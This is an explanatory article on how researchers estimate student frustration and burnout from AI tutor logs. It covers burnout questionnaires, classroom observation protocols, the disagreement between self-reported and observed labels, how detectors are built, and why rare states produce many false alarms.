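# Measuring student frustration and burnout from interactions with AI tutors: validity, and the risks of optimising for the measure

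## What frustration and burnout are, and what an AI tutor records

An AI tutor is software that teaches one student at a time. Some AI tutors follow fixed rules to set problems, check each step of the answer and give prepared hints. Others, called LLM tutors, talk with the student using a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both kinds record what the student does, and for more than a decade researchers have tried to estimate from such records how the student feels. They hope to detect frustration, which comes and goes within a lesson, and more recently burnout, which can last for months. With a good estimate, a school could offer help sooner, and a developer could find the exercises that make students give up.

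Suppose a student sends the tutor a few messages of two or three words each, asks for four hints in a row and logs off after six minutes. The student may be stuck and frustrated, but could also have slept badly, had a bus to catch, or got the last answer needed to complete the assignment. The database would hold the same rows in all four cases, so these records alone can't show whether the student is frustrated.

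### Frustration, confusion and boredom

Frustration is a short-lived unpleasant state that arises when something blocks a student from a goal. Confusion arises when the student cannot make the material fit together, and boredom when the task does not hold their attention. D'Mello and Jensen, in *Emotional Learning Analytics*, distinguish the three by the problem each signals: frustration indicates a challenge the student cannot easily overcome, confusion a problem with knowledge, and boredom a lack of stimulation. They prefer the term "affective state" to "emotion" because scholars dispute whether confusion is an emotion, and they distinguish these states from moods and lasting character traits. Their chapter opens with one author's account of successfully learning a new statistical method, during which confusion and frustration alternated with hope and delight.

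A student's behaviour does not reliably show which of these states they are in. Much research on tutors concerns "gaming the system", which means exploiting the software to get answers without learning the material, for example by clicking through hints until the solution appears. *Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0 Technical and Training Manual*, by Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo, describes a method for trained observers to code students in class. They code behaviour and affect separately because a student who games the system may be bored or frustrated. The student with the four hints could be gaming the system, but the hints alone would not show whether that student was bored or frustrated.

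### Burnout

Burnout is a lasting condition with three dimensions. *Detecting Burnout Among Undergraduate Computing Students with Supervised Machine Learning* (Yeskuatov, Foo and Chua, 2025) describes these in students as exhaustion (physical and emotional fatigue from studying), cynicism (indifference to one's studies and doubt that they matter) and low professional efficacy (a poor sense of one's competence as a student). *How to Measure Burnout Accurately and Ethically* (Maslach and Leiter, 2021) traces the concept to interviews and observations among health and human service workers in the 1970s, and the World Health Organization still defines burnout as occupational. Student burnout extends the concept by analogy, with the course in place of the job.

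The most common instrument is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire. Its student form has 16 statements, and students rate how often each applies, from 0 ("never") to 6 ("every day"). Five statements are about exhaustion, five about cynicism and six about efficacy. *Nursing students' personality (Temperament and Character), burnout symptoms, and health and well-being*, a study that used a Swedish translation, gives the examples "I feel emotionally drained by my studies" for exhaustion and "I doubt the significance of my studies" for cynicism. For efficacy, students rate how often they feel confident of getting things done, so a low score is a sign of burnout.

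Averaging the ratings within each dimension gives three scores. Maslach and Leiter object to adding these together because very different combinations can produce the same total. Exhaustion alone is not an adequate measure of burnout either. The publisher's guide, Mind Garden's *Maslach Burnout Inventory™ (MBI)*, distinguishes people with the full pattern from people who are only exhausted, whom it classes as "overextended", and reports that the two groups experience work differently. Detecting tiredness in students, however accurately, would therefore leave cynicism and efficacy unmeasured.

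There is no agreed score above which a person counts as burned out. Early editions of the inventory's manual split a reference population into thirds and labelled the top third "high". According to Mind Garden's *The Problem with Cut-Offs for the Maslach Burnout Inventory* (2018), these cut-offs were arbitrary and had no diagnostic validity, and the 2016 edition dropped them. Researchers who want a yes-or-no label therefore choose their own cut-off. Yeskuatov and colleagues set it at an average of 3, "a few times a month", reasoning that burnout should mean recurring rather than occasional symptoms. For efficacy, they counted an average of 3 or less as low. *Behaviour-based functional and dysfunctional strategies of medical students to cope with burnout*, which used a closely related 15-item version, counted efficacy as low when the six ratings summed to less than 24, an average below 4.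 A student who averages 3.5 has low efficacy by the second rule but not by the first. Such differences help explain why published rates of burnout among medical students range from 7% to 75%, and the output of a detector trained on yes-or-no labels depends on the cut-off its makers chose.

The psychologist Renzo Bianchi argues that the inventory fails to measure what it is supposed to measure, and that its problems cast doubt on the idea of burnout itself. Maslach and Leiter, who defend the inventory, say they never designed it to diagnose an individual. The student form is for adults at college or university, and Mind Garden lists no form for schoolchildren, though many AI tutors serve schoolchildren.

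### Seconds and months

Frustration and burnout have very different time scales. According to the University of Pennsylvania's description of BROMP, the classroom method of Ocumpaugh and colleagues, an observer has up to 20 seconds to decide on a student's state. The observer records only the first state seen, and the label covers only those seconds. By contrast, a student who answers "a few times a month" on the burnout inventory has to look back over at least a month, and the higher and lower answers make sense only over a longer period.

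Burnout can't be measured by adding up moments of frustration. A student who loves a course could hit a frustrating problem every day and still be further from burnout than one who does the exercises without any annoyance because they no longer care how the course turns out.

Well-being, meaning how well a student's life is going, is broader than frustration or burnout. It also depends on friendships, health and a sense of purpose. A student can therefore be calm but lonely, or frustrated by a proof during a very good year.

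### What the tutor records, and what it misses

Rule-based tutors and other learning platforms typically log response times, numbers of attempts, errors, hint requests, movement between pages and task completion (*Using Machine Learning to Measure Self-Efficacy Belief Through Learners' Interaction Traces*, 2026). Platforms whose lessons include video may also log each play and pause. An LLM tutor also logs its conversation with the student.

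*Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues* (Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal, 2025) gives a good example of such a record. The data come from PyTutor, an LLM tutor for introductory programming that 261 undergraduates at three American institutions used over two semesters. They include 16,986 conversational turns and 19,782 code snippets, with timestamps that let the researchers calculate the length of each session and how many days each student was active.

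Some of these quantities are already interpretations. Zhang and colleagues had to define a "session" because a tutor does not log one. They defined it as a block of activity bounded by 60 minutes of inactivity, so extending a dinner break from 50 to 70 minutes would turn one long session into two short ones. Response times also need interpretation, since a student who types nothing for four minutes could be thinking hard or talking on the phone.

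Most students also left little data. The median PyTutor user had one session, and a typical session lasted about 12 minutes. That is long enough for about 37 BROMP-length observations, so a researcher could look for frustration in it, but it is too short to be evidence of burnout, which lasts for months.

More data from the same tutor would help only up to a point, because much of what matters happens elsewhere. Yeskuatov and colleagues name money troubles, family expectations, examinations and a lack of social support among the pressures that put students at risk of burnout, and link burnout to disrupted sleep. A tutor normally logs none of this, nor the student's other courses or paid work. A student who solves the exercises on paper or with another chatbot looks inactive in its logs.

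Logs also miss some of what happens in front of the screen. *FLoRA* (2025), a paper on software that supports students in managing their own learning, points out that some of the mental work involved, such as checking one's own understanding, may leave no discernible trace in a log. Similarly, *Is Log-Traced Engagement Enough?* (2026) argues that logs probably capture only the behavioural side of engagement, not its cognitive and emotional sides.

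### Four questions to ask of a score

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what one cares about. Every estimate of frustration from interaction data uses proxies because, as D'Mello and Jensen note, nobody can measure an affective state directly. Proxies can fail in ways that are hard to detect from the data alone. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) discusses models that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The models predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally ill patients with good access, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Hint requests could fail similarly as a proxy for frustration. They depend on both how stuck a student is and how willing the student is to ask, so a detector that relies heavily on them will miss frustrated students who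 don't ask for hints.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the state it is named after. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, attach validity to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular purpose, not to the test itself. *Toward Trait-Aware Learning Analytics* (2026) applies a similar rule to personality. It recommends checking log-based proxies against surveys before use, and allows weaker proxies for studying trends across an institution but not for assessing a single student. A rough frustration score might likewise be good enough to find a badly worded exercise but far from good enough to justify calling a parent.

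Four plain questions cover most of what one needs to know.

A frustration score should rise when trained observers see frustration or when students report it, but this comparison is only as good as the other measure. Two scores that both count hints will agree even if hints have nothing to do with frustration. Observers and students also do not always agree with each other. According to *Says Who?*, a paper on the sources of emotion labels, research on detectors often overlooks this problem.

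A measure of frustration or burnout should differ from measures of other states, which researchers look for in much the same data. *Behavioral and Performance Indicators of Depression and Anxiety in Electronic Learning Systems* (2026) compares event logs from an online course platform with questionnaires on depression and anxiety. Some overlap would be natural, since these things are related, but a "burnout score" made from such logs would be mislabelled if it followed depression, or just low marks, more closely than it followed the burnout inventory.

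A frustration score should help predict who abandons a problem, and a burnout score should help predict who stops coming to class. Whether they do is often the easiest question to answer and the easiest to read too much into. Gray and Bergner, in *A Practitioner's Guide to Measurement in Learning Analytics*, give the example of attendance, which may well predict test scores although nobody would call it a measure of ability.

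A measure that works for one group of students may not work for another, because logs reflect how the teacher used the software. If one teacher tells the class to read every hint and another deducts marks for using hints, four hints in a row mean different things in the two classes. Gray and Bergner cite an analysis of 829 courses, which found that measures of engagement based on online activity did not transfer well from one course to another.

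*Starting Seatwork Earlier as a Valid Measure of Student Engagement* (2025) partly validates a measure taken from tutor logs. It used a year of logs from 222 students on Cognitive Tutor, a rule-based mathematics tutor, to measure how late they started work and how early they stopped. These habits were fairly stable from month to month and improved predictions of learning beyond time on task alone. They also predicted state test scores for 818 seventh-graders on a different system, i-Ready. This is good evidence that the habits predict learning and that the result transfers to another system, but it does not establish that a late start reflects low motivation rather than a slow laptop or a teacher who talks for the first ten minutes.

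Stability of that kind is called reliability, and how much of it a score needs depends on the state being measured. A burnout score that swung wildly from one day to the next would be suspect, but a frustration score should swing because frustration does. A score that does well on all four questions may do worse once developers train a tutor to improve it, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes.

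### Counting hits and misses

Detectors are statistical models that estimate a student's state from interaction data. Studies report their results in a few statistics, and an invented example shows how these are related. An observer labels 1,000 short moments of tutor use as frustrated or not, and a detector flags the moments it classes as frustrated.

| | Observer: frustrated | Observer: not frustrated | Total |
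|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the moment | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Detector does not flag it | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of moments when the student is frustrated, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of those frustrated moments that the detector flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 30 of 100, or 30%, and the other 70 flags are false alarms.

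Accuracy, the share of all moments that the detector classifies correctly, is much higher at 91%. But it is nearly useless here, because a detector that never flagged anyone would score 95%. Yeskuatov and colleagues warn of the same problem with burnout. If 10% of students have it, a model that always predicts "no burnout" is 90% accurate.

Kappa corrects for this by measuring how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. The detector flags 10% of moments and the observer labels 5% as frustrated, so by chance they would agree on 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86 of the moments. The observed agreement is 0.91, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers also use kappa to compare two human observers.

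The AUC can't be calculated from the table alone, because it uses the detector's underlying scores and not just its flags. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen frustrated moment a higher score than a randomly chosen other moment. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking; most of the affect detectors that D'Mello and Jensen review score well below 1. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing studies but a poor guide to how many flags will be right. If only 10 of the 1,000 moments were frustrated, and the detector flagged the same proportions of frustrated and other moments as before, its AUC would not change. But it would flag 6 moments correctly and about 73 wrongly, and its precision would fall from 30% to about 8%.

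## How researchers decide that a student is frustrated

Researchers train a detector on stretches of log data that somebody has already labelled with a judgement of the student's state. An algorithm looks for patterns of clicks and timings that go with each label. Researchers then test the detector on labelled data they held back from training, and count it as right when it agrees with the labels. Mistakes in the labels therefore distort both the training and the test.

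### Asking, watching and replaying

Researchers get frustration labels from students who report their feelings as they work, from trained observers in the classroom, or from people who review a recording afterwards.

The main reason to ask students is that nobody else has direct access to the feeling. Students may also admit on a screen to frustration they would hide from classmates, and software can ask thousands of them at once, at home or at school. But as *Says Who?* points out, people present themselves favourably even in anonymous surveys. Some give whatever answer takes the least effort, and some can't tell what they are feeling. According to Ocumpaugh and colleagues, young children are reasonably good at telling good feelings from bad ones but don't yet sort them into the categories adults use.

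Observers can see a student's face, posture and screen, and can apply the same standard to the whole class. They can also leave out feelings unrelated to the software, such as when a student is upset after a quarrel with a friend. But they can't see feelings that a student hides, and they miss the other students while they watch one.

Recordings let a coder pause and look again, but coding video is slow, and a camera misses students who turn their heads or leave their seats. Coders can instead read a replay of the log, which is two to six times faster than other methods but leaves out faces and gestures. Language models now do some of this coding for chats with LLM tutors.

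Students can also label the emotions in their own recordings. In *Identifying and Modeling Epistemic Emotions in Collaborative Problem-Solving*, Anindho and Blanchard describe a study in which people who had solved problems in groups watched themselves afterwards and named what they had felt. This avoids interrupting the work but relies on memory. The method of asking also affected the answers, as participants mentioned confusion more often when they volunteered a report than when the researchers prompted them. In an earlier study by Afzal and Robinson (2009), students were so uncomfortable labelling videos of themselves that the researchers abandoned the procedure.

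### How a BROMP observer works

Many of the best-known detectors were trained on observations made with BROMP, the classroom protocol of Ocumpaugh and colleagues. Before a session, the observer types each student's login name into a phone app, which then cycles through the names in the same order until the session ends. According to the University of Pennsylvania, the fixed order prevents a bias towards the more interesting events in the room. An observer free to choose might keep watching a student who is thumping the desk, and would then overestimate how common frustration is.

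The observer stands diagonally behind the student and watches out of the corner of their eye. They have 20 seconds to identify the first state they see, and only that state counts. For example, a student might look either confused or bored, then laugh at something across the room. If the observer still can't tell whether the student was confused or bored, they record a question mark rather than delight. When a student seems both confused and frustrated, the observer records whichever is stronger.

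The observer enters one code for behaviour and one for affect, and the app records the time. Researchers can then match the codes to what the student was doing in the software during those seconds.

To become certified, a trainee reads the manual, shadows a certified trainer in class, and then takes a test. The trainer and trainee code the same student simultaneously when signalled, usually at least 60 times. The trainee passes with a kappa of at least 0.6 each for behaviour and affect. Ocumpaugh and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds are arbitrary, and other researchers have proposed thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8.

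A trainee can pass this test without recognising any frustration. Observers typically code frustration about 5% of the time, so 60 observations would include about three frustrated moments. For example, the trainer might code 50 moments as concentration, four as confusion, three as boredom and three as frustration. A trainee who mistook all three frustrated students for concentrating ones, but agreed on everything else, would have a kappa of about 0.8 and pass comfortably. The manual mentions a guideline of at least ten instances of each state but says that this is hard to reach. At a rate of 5%, ten instances of frustration would take about 200 observations. The calculation also leaves out every moment that either person coded with a question mark, so kappa measures agreement only on the moments that both found clear enough to code.

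Observers may also affect the frustration they are measuring. Liu, Gurung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Observer Effects on Student Affect*, studied middle-school students on ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. They ran existing detectors on the students' logs and compared days with and without BROMP observers in the room. Detected frustration averaged 0.4% with observers present and 0.8% without. Students also gamed the system less and were off task less when observers were present.

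Liu and colleagues suggest that students may work harder and feel less frustrated with another adult in the room, in which case the labels are correct but the rates are not typical of other days. Or students may hide their frustration, in which case some labels are false. The detectors use only logs, so hiding facial expressions could not by itself have caused the drop. Students must have used the software differently on observation days, though working diligently could also be a way to hide frustration. Those days might also have differed in other ways, such as the work the teacher set.

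### The dispute over outward signs

A more basic objection is that emotions may not have reliable outward signs at all. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) challenge the common assumption that a person's emotional state can be readily inferred from their facial movements. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings to test whether anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise each have a distinctive expression, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

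Anger is the closest of the six to frustration. People in urban cultures scowl only about 35% of the time when they are angry, according to meta-analyses cited in Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, so an observer who relied on scowls would miss most of the anger. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a later study in which experts coded the facial muscles in 604 photographs to see whether each of 13 kinds of emotion had a consistent set of movements. The movements varied too much to identify the emotion. Barrett and her co-authors say that software may detect a facial movement without detecting its psychological meaning, and Technology Networks' *Facial Expression Analysis Tells Us Little About Emotion* quotes them naming education as one of the settings that concern them.

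The people who build detectors from BROMP labels accept much of this. The manual warns that a student who is concentrating may scowl, that many frustrated people smile, and that a yawn may mean boredom or a late night. In one of its examples, a student laughs and tells a friend that the software is stupid, in order to hide being overwhelmed, and the observer might rightly code the student as frustrated. Local researchers who helped adapt BROMP for India also advised that students there consider it inappropriate to express frustration, so observers in India code contempt instead.

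Ocumpaugh and colleagues reply that BROMP observers consider the face together with posture, speech, the screen and what has just happened in the room. In the developers' experience, observers who concentrate on particular cues agree with one another much less. Ocumpaugh and colleagues add that alternatives such as heart-rate and posture sensors are no more direct, because researchers still need observers or students to tell them what the signals mean. They also argue that a student can feel more than one thing at once, so an observer and a student who name different states could both be right.

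This is a good answer to the criticism that faces are ambiguous, but it does not show that the observers' judgements are correct. Two people with the same training and background can make the same mistake. Looking at the screen also risks circularity. An observer who codes frustration partly because a student got three answers in a row wrong will agree with a detector that counts wrong answers, even if the student didn't mind.

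### What asking changes, and what "frustrated" means

Asking students how they feel avoids having to infer frustration from outward signs, but the question itself can change what they feel. Wixon and Arroyo (2014), in *When the Question is Part of the Answer*, investigated whether self-reports bias students' emotions in a tutor called Wayang Outpost. *Says Who?* cites evidence that reporting an emotion changes what students feel afterwards, and Ocumpaugh and colleagues cite an experiment by Kassam and Mendes (2013) in which labelling an emotion altered the body's response to it. A pop-up asking about mood may well also make a student who is halfway through a hard problem more frustrated. Frequent questions produce more labels but disturb the lesson more, while infrequent ones may miss short episodes of frustration.

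Students also have to mean roughly the same thing by "frustrated". Wixon, Allessio and colleagues (2015), in *La Mort du Chercheur*, tested this with 81 seventh-graders at two Californian schools. Each student placed stickers bearing ten emotion words where they thought each belonged on a sheet with two axes, one from "bad" to "great" and the other from "sleepy" to "hyper". The researchers converted the positions to scores from −3 to +3 on each axis. They had expected students to place "frustrated" in the corner for unpleasant, high-energy feelings.

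The students agreed that frustration is unpleasant, placing it at −1.65 on average, but they differed on how energetic it is. Its average energy was −0.17, close to neutral, with a standard deviation of 1.33. If the placements were roughly bell-shaped, about a third of students put it more than 1.33 points from that average, some towards "sleepy" and others towards "hyper". Frustrated students may therefore slump in the chair or hammer the keys, which would leave different traces in a log. A detector trained on self-reports would have to learn to label both as frustration.

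Wixon and colleagues acknowledge that students in the study were thinking about words, not reporting feelings as they had them, and that each sticker they placed could influence where they put the next. As many as 23 of the 81 students left the "frustrated" sticker off the sheet. Despite these limits, the study is a reason not to assume that everyone who picks from a menu of one-word emotions understands the words in the same way.

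### Two sets of labels for the same students

*Says Who?* (2024), by Andres Felipe Zambrano and colleagues, is useful because it is one of the few studies that collect both kinds of label from the same students. The 124 students attended an urban middle school in the south-eastern United States. Over two days of science lessons, they played Crystal Island, a game in which the player investigates an outbreak of illness at a research station on a remote island.

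Two certified BROMP observers made 1,716 observations, about 14 per student. Each lasted up to 20 seconds, so they cover less than five minutes of play per student. Meanwhile, a character in the game texted students on a virtual phone to ask how they felt, and they chose an answer from a list. Of the 547 self-reports, 520 were triggered when students reached a milestone in the game, and students volunteered the other 27.

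The table shows how often each state appeared in the labels the researchers tallied. The last column is about the detectors they built from those labels.

| State | Observers' codes | Students' reports | Correlation between the two detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrating / focused | 82.2% | 28.9% | 0.20 |
| Bored | 4.7% | 31.7% | 0.09 |
| Confused | 6.6% | 13.4% | 0.01 |
| Delighted / happy | 1.3% | 16.8% | 0.24 |
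| Frustrated | 5.1% | 7.6% | 0.16 |
| Nervous | not coded | 1.5% | n/a |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the observers worked through the class in a fixed order, while most self-reports came at milestones, when students might feel unusually bored or happy because they had just finished something. Zambrano and colleagues therefore trained one set of detectors on the observers' labels and another on the students' reports. Both sets could use the same 98 features, drawn from the game logs and a survey that students took before playing. The researchers ran both sets on the same 15,964 clips of 20 seconds.

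The correlation between the two frustration detectors was only 0.16. Their outputs should have matched closely if the two kinds of label measured the same thing and the detectors had learned it well. The rates of frustration in the labels were fairly similar, at 5.1% and 7.6%, but the labels could have marked different moments. The two detectors also relied on entirely different features. More strangely, when the detector trained on self-reports indicated boredom, the observer-trained detectors were more likely to indicate confusion than boredom.

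This may mean that at least one set of labels is often wrong. A student who can't do the task may say "bored" because it is less embarrassing than "confused". An observer may think that a student who sits still and stares at the screen is concentrating, and Zambrano and colleagues suggest that their observers may have coded some other states as concentration. They also found signs that the observers' labels were more consistent than the students'. After they thinned out the observers' labels so that frustration was about as common as in the self-reports, the frustration detector trained on the observers' labels reached an AUC of 0.78, against 0.67 for the one trained on self-reports. But consistent labels can still be wrong, for example if an observer always mistakes stillness for concentration.

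The paper's preferred explanation is that each label captures a different part of the student's state. On this view, observers pick up what a student displays at that moment, whereas a student's own report also reflects interest in the subject and confidence in their ability. A student with little confidence who gets stuck might look confused but feel bored. Consistent with this, the detectors trained on self-reports used students' tastes in video games, which don't change from minute to minute, more often than those trained on observations. The boredom detector trained on self-reports also correlated with low confidence in science (−0.29 with self-efficacy), while the one trained on observations correlated with learning less from the game (−0.39, among the 46 students with scores on both tests). Such correlations would be unlikely if either set of boredom labels were pure noise.

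The evidence for frustration is much thinner. Neither frustration detector had a statistically significant correlation with confidence, interest, prior knowledge or learning. The closest support is that clips with self-reported frustration and observed boredom were somewhat more common among students with low confidence (correlation −0.18). The argument that both labels are valid therefore relies mainly on the evidence for boredom, and extending it to frustration is a reasonable guess.

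A tutor programmed to step in when frustration persists would do so at different times depending on whether its developers had used observers' labels or students' self-reports. Nasiar, Zambrano and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Different Measurement Approaches on Student Affect Transitions*, used the same students and detectors to study how long emotions last. They measured how strongly a state in one 20-second clip was linked to the same state in the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. For concentration, the figure was 0.95 with the observer-trained detectors and 0.43 with those trained on self-reports. For frustration, the figures were 0.05 and 0.12.

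### How noisy labels limit a detector's score

There is a third explanation for the correlation of 0.16, which is that the detectors are simply imprecise. Random error in two measures makes them correlate less than the things they measure. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904, and the result is known as the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

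Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences and not noise. If a detector's scores have a reliability of 0.9, the labels have a reliability of 0.6, and the true correlation between what they measure is 0.7, researchers would observe a correlation of 0.7 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.51. Even a perfect detector, with a reliability of 1 and a true correlation of 1, would reach only √0.6, or about 0.77, because the labels are noisy.

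Solving the formula for the true correlation shows that the observed 0.16 could reflect either a weak or a strong relationship. If each frustration detector had a reliability of 0.8, the true correlation would be 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2, and the two would be measuring nearly unrelated things. If each had a reliability of 0.2, the true correlation would be 0.8, and they would be measuring much the same thing badly. The detectors agreed only weakly with their own labels (a kappa of 0.26 for the one trained on self-reports and 0.12 for the one trained on observations), which suggests a lot of noise. But those figures can't be used in the formula, because kappa is not a reliability in this sense. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is doubtful for detectors that use the same logs. A more direct test would be to have observers code students at the moment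 the students report their feelings, and to repeat this many times. Zambrano and colleagues propose interviewing students when the two detectors disagree.

The same limit applies to yes-or-no labels. If a student is frustrated in 50 of 1,000 moments, an observer might correctly label 35 of those, miss the other 15, and wrongly label 15 calm moments as frustrated. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 50 real cases, but only 35 of its flags would match the observer's labels. Its measured precision and recall would both be 70%, and its kappa would be about 0.68. The researchers would report that the detector made 30 mistakes, when the observer had made all of them.

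Random errors like these make a good detector look worse than it is. More training labels help because the errors tend to cancel out, which is why, as Ocumpaugh and colleagues note, many rough labels together can be more dependable than a few very good ones. Systematic errors make a detector look better than it is. If observers regularly code quiet frustration as concentration, a detector can learn to do the same. Researchers who test it on those observers' labels will then count each repeated mistake as a success, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

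## Detecting frustration from clicks, hints and response times

Researchers build most frustration detectors in much the same way. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity* (Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues, 2025) describes recent examples built for MATHia, Carnegie Learning's mathematics tutor. Middle-school students in a small city in the north-eastern United States used MATHia in their regular lessons in the 2023–24 school year. The researchers mainly wanted to test whether the detectors worked equally well for different groups of students, so they used common algorithms with default settings and did not try to maximise accuracy. Their results are therefore a fair indication of what the usual procedure achieves.

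### Building the MATHia detector

BROMP observers produced the labels by coding 163 students over five class periods. The paper mistakenly gives the total number of observations as 591, which is the number coded as engaged concentration. Adding the 109 observations of confusion, 86 of boredom, 42 of frustration and two of delight brings the total to 830. The paper's percentages fit that total. For example, it reports frustration as 5.06%, which is 42 of 830. The frustration detector therefore had 42 positive examples to learn from, about one for every four students.

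Next, the researchers matched each observation to a clip, meaning the student's actions in MATHia during the 20 seconds before the observer's entry. The observers' devices and the server must show the same time, because if an observer's phone ran 20 seconds slow, every label from it would be matched to the wrong clip. In *Sensor-Free or Sensor-Full*, Paquette, Mott and colleagues built detectors for vMedic, a game that trains army medics, and set the devices and the server by the same internet clock.

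A clip is a list of events, but most learning algorithms need a fixed set of numbers. Nasiar and colleagues calculated 157 such numbers, called features, for each observation, including counts of errors and attempts, and changes in the level of hint. For example, if a student entered a wrong answer, asked for a hint, paused for 11 seconds and entered another wrong answer, the features for that clip could record two attempts, two errors, one more level of hint and a pause of 11 seconds. The researchers gave priority to features from the clip but added some from earlier in the session, which can show whether the student has just run into trouble or has been stuck for ten minutes.

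No single feature is a reliable sign of frustration. *Sensor-free Affect Detection in Learning Environments* (Morais, Goldoni and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies of detectors that use only interaction data. The frustration detectors used the number of tasks completed or answered correctly, the history of actions, hint requests and periods of inactivity. The review lists the same features for engagement. A detector therefore has to learn which combinations of features go with which state, because a long pause could count towards either.

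Because frustration is rare, an algorithm in training can be right almost every time by never predicting it, and may learn nothing else. Nasiar and colleagues addressed this with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of a rare state by blending real examples with similar features. Paquette and colleagues copied the rare examples. Both teams altered only the training data. If they had also balanced the test data, they would have measured how well the detector works in a class where students are frustrated half the time.

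Oversampling, as this is called, also changes what the scores mean. Suppose a detector learns from data in which half the examples show frustration, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that data. In a real class, frustration is much rarer. At a base rate of 5%, the odds of frustration are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for each score must be divided by 19. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. A score of 0.5 becomes a probability of 5%. Unless the developers have corrected for the oversampling, anyone who reads the raw score as the chance that a student is frustrated will overestimate it.

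Nasiar and colleagues chose features by forward selection, which starts with none and adds them one at a time according to how much each improves the AUC. They tried five algorithms, including logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the features, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

Finally, they divided the students into four groups, trained the detector on three and tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. No student's clips were in both the training and the test data. If they had been, the detector could have learned that one particular slow typist was often frustrated, then scored well by recognising that student's typing in the test. At least 16 of the 19 studies that Morais and colleagues reviewed separated students this way.

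The best frustration detector, built with XGBoost, had an AUC of 0.74. The best detectors for the other states had AUCs of 0.68 for boredom, 0.66 for engaged concentration and 0.65 for confusion. The frustration estimate is too uncertain to show that frustration is the easiest of the four to detect. With 42 frustrated and 788 other observations, a standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC gives a 95% range of roughly 0.65 to 0.83. This range is slightly too narrow because the formula treats the observations as independent, but the observers coded each student about five times.

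The 0.74 may also be slightly too high. The other four algorithms scored between 0.63 and 0.71 for frustration, and choosing the best of five by test score favours one that did well on that test by chance. Each round of training used only about 31 real examples of frustration and had 157 features to choose from, so some features could easily look informative by chance.

### One flag in ten

A simple model shows what an AUC of 0.74 would mean for a teacher who sees the flags. Suppose the detector's scores for frustrated moments follow a bell curve, and its scores for other moments follow a second bell curve of the same width but with a lower average. Statisticians call this the equal-variance normal model. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

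AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.74 gives a d of about 0.91, so the curves overlap heavily. If the developers put the threshold for a flag halfway between the two averages, then:

sensitivity = specificity = Φ(d / 2) = Φ(0.455) ≈ 0.675

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of moments without frustration that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. Both are about two-thirds. At a base rate of 5%, moments without frustration are 19 times as common as moments with it. The detector flags about a third of the moments without frustration, so most of its flags are false alarms. The table shows the results for 1,000 moments, at this threshold and at a stricter one.

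| Threshold | Frustrated moments flagged (of 50) | Other moments flagged (of 950) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the averages | 34 | 309 | 10% |
| Strict enough to flag only 5% of other moments | 12 | 48 | 20% |

With the halfway threshold, about one flag in ten is correct. The stricter threshold doubles the precision but misses more than three-quarters of the frustrated moments. If the threshold were raised until half of the flags were correct, the detector would catch fewer than 1% of frustrated moments. A detector would need an AUC of about 0.89 to catch 60% of frustrated moments with three flags in ten correct.

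Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, so the actual numbers would differ. Some of the "false alarms" might also be moments when the observer missed real frustration. But most of the false alarm problem comes from frustration being rare, and no choice of threshold can remove it. When the flag appears, the chance that the student is frustrated rises from one in 20 to one in ten. That could be enough to justify something harmless, such as making the hint button more visible, but not a note in the student's file.

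A detector that analyses the previous 20 seconds can recognise frustration only after it has begun, which may be too late to prevent it. *From Reaction to Anticipation* (2024) found that detectors could predict frustration better than chance up to 40 seconds ahead, boredom up to 50 seconds ahead and confusion up to 120 seconds ahead. But a detector can beat chance and still raise many false alarms, as even one with an AUC of 0.74 does.

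### Averaging over many clips

A detector that is poor at judging single moments can still be useful for comparing large numbers of them. With the halfway threshold, the share of clips that the detector flags depends on how often students are frustrated:

share flagged = 0.325 + 0.35 × share frustrated

The detector flags about 34% of clips in a class that is frustrated 5% of the time, and about 38% in a class that is frustrated 15% of the time. A dashboard that reported the first class as "34% frustrated" would overstate its frustration by a factor of about seven. With enough clips, however, comparing the flag rates would still reveal that the second class is frustrated more often.

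One student produces 135 clips of 20 seconds in a 45-minute lesson. With so few clips, the share flagged would typically vary by about four percentage points through chance alone, which is as large as the difference to be detected. A class of 25 students produces 3,375 clips in the same lesson, which reduces the typical variation to about 0.8 points, small enough for a tripling of frustration to stand out. The same calculation suggests that it would take about 25 lessons to learn as much about one student as about a class in a single lesson.

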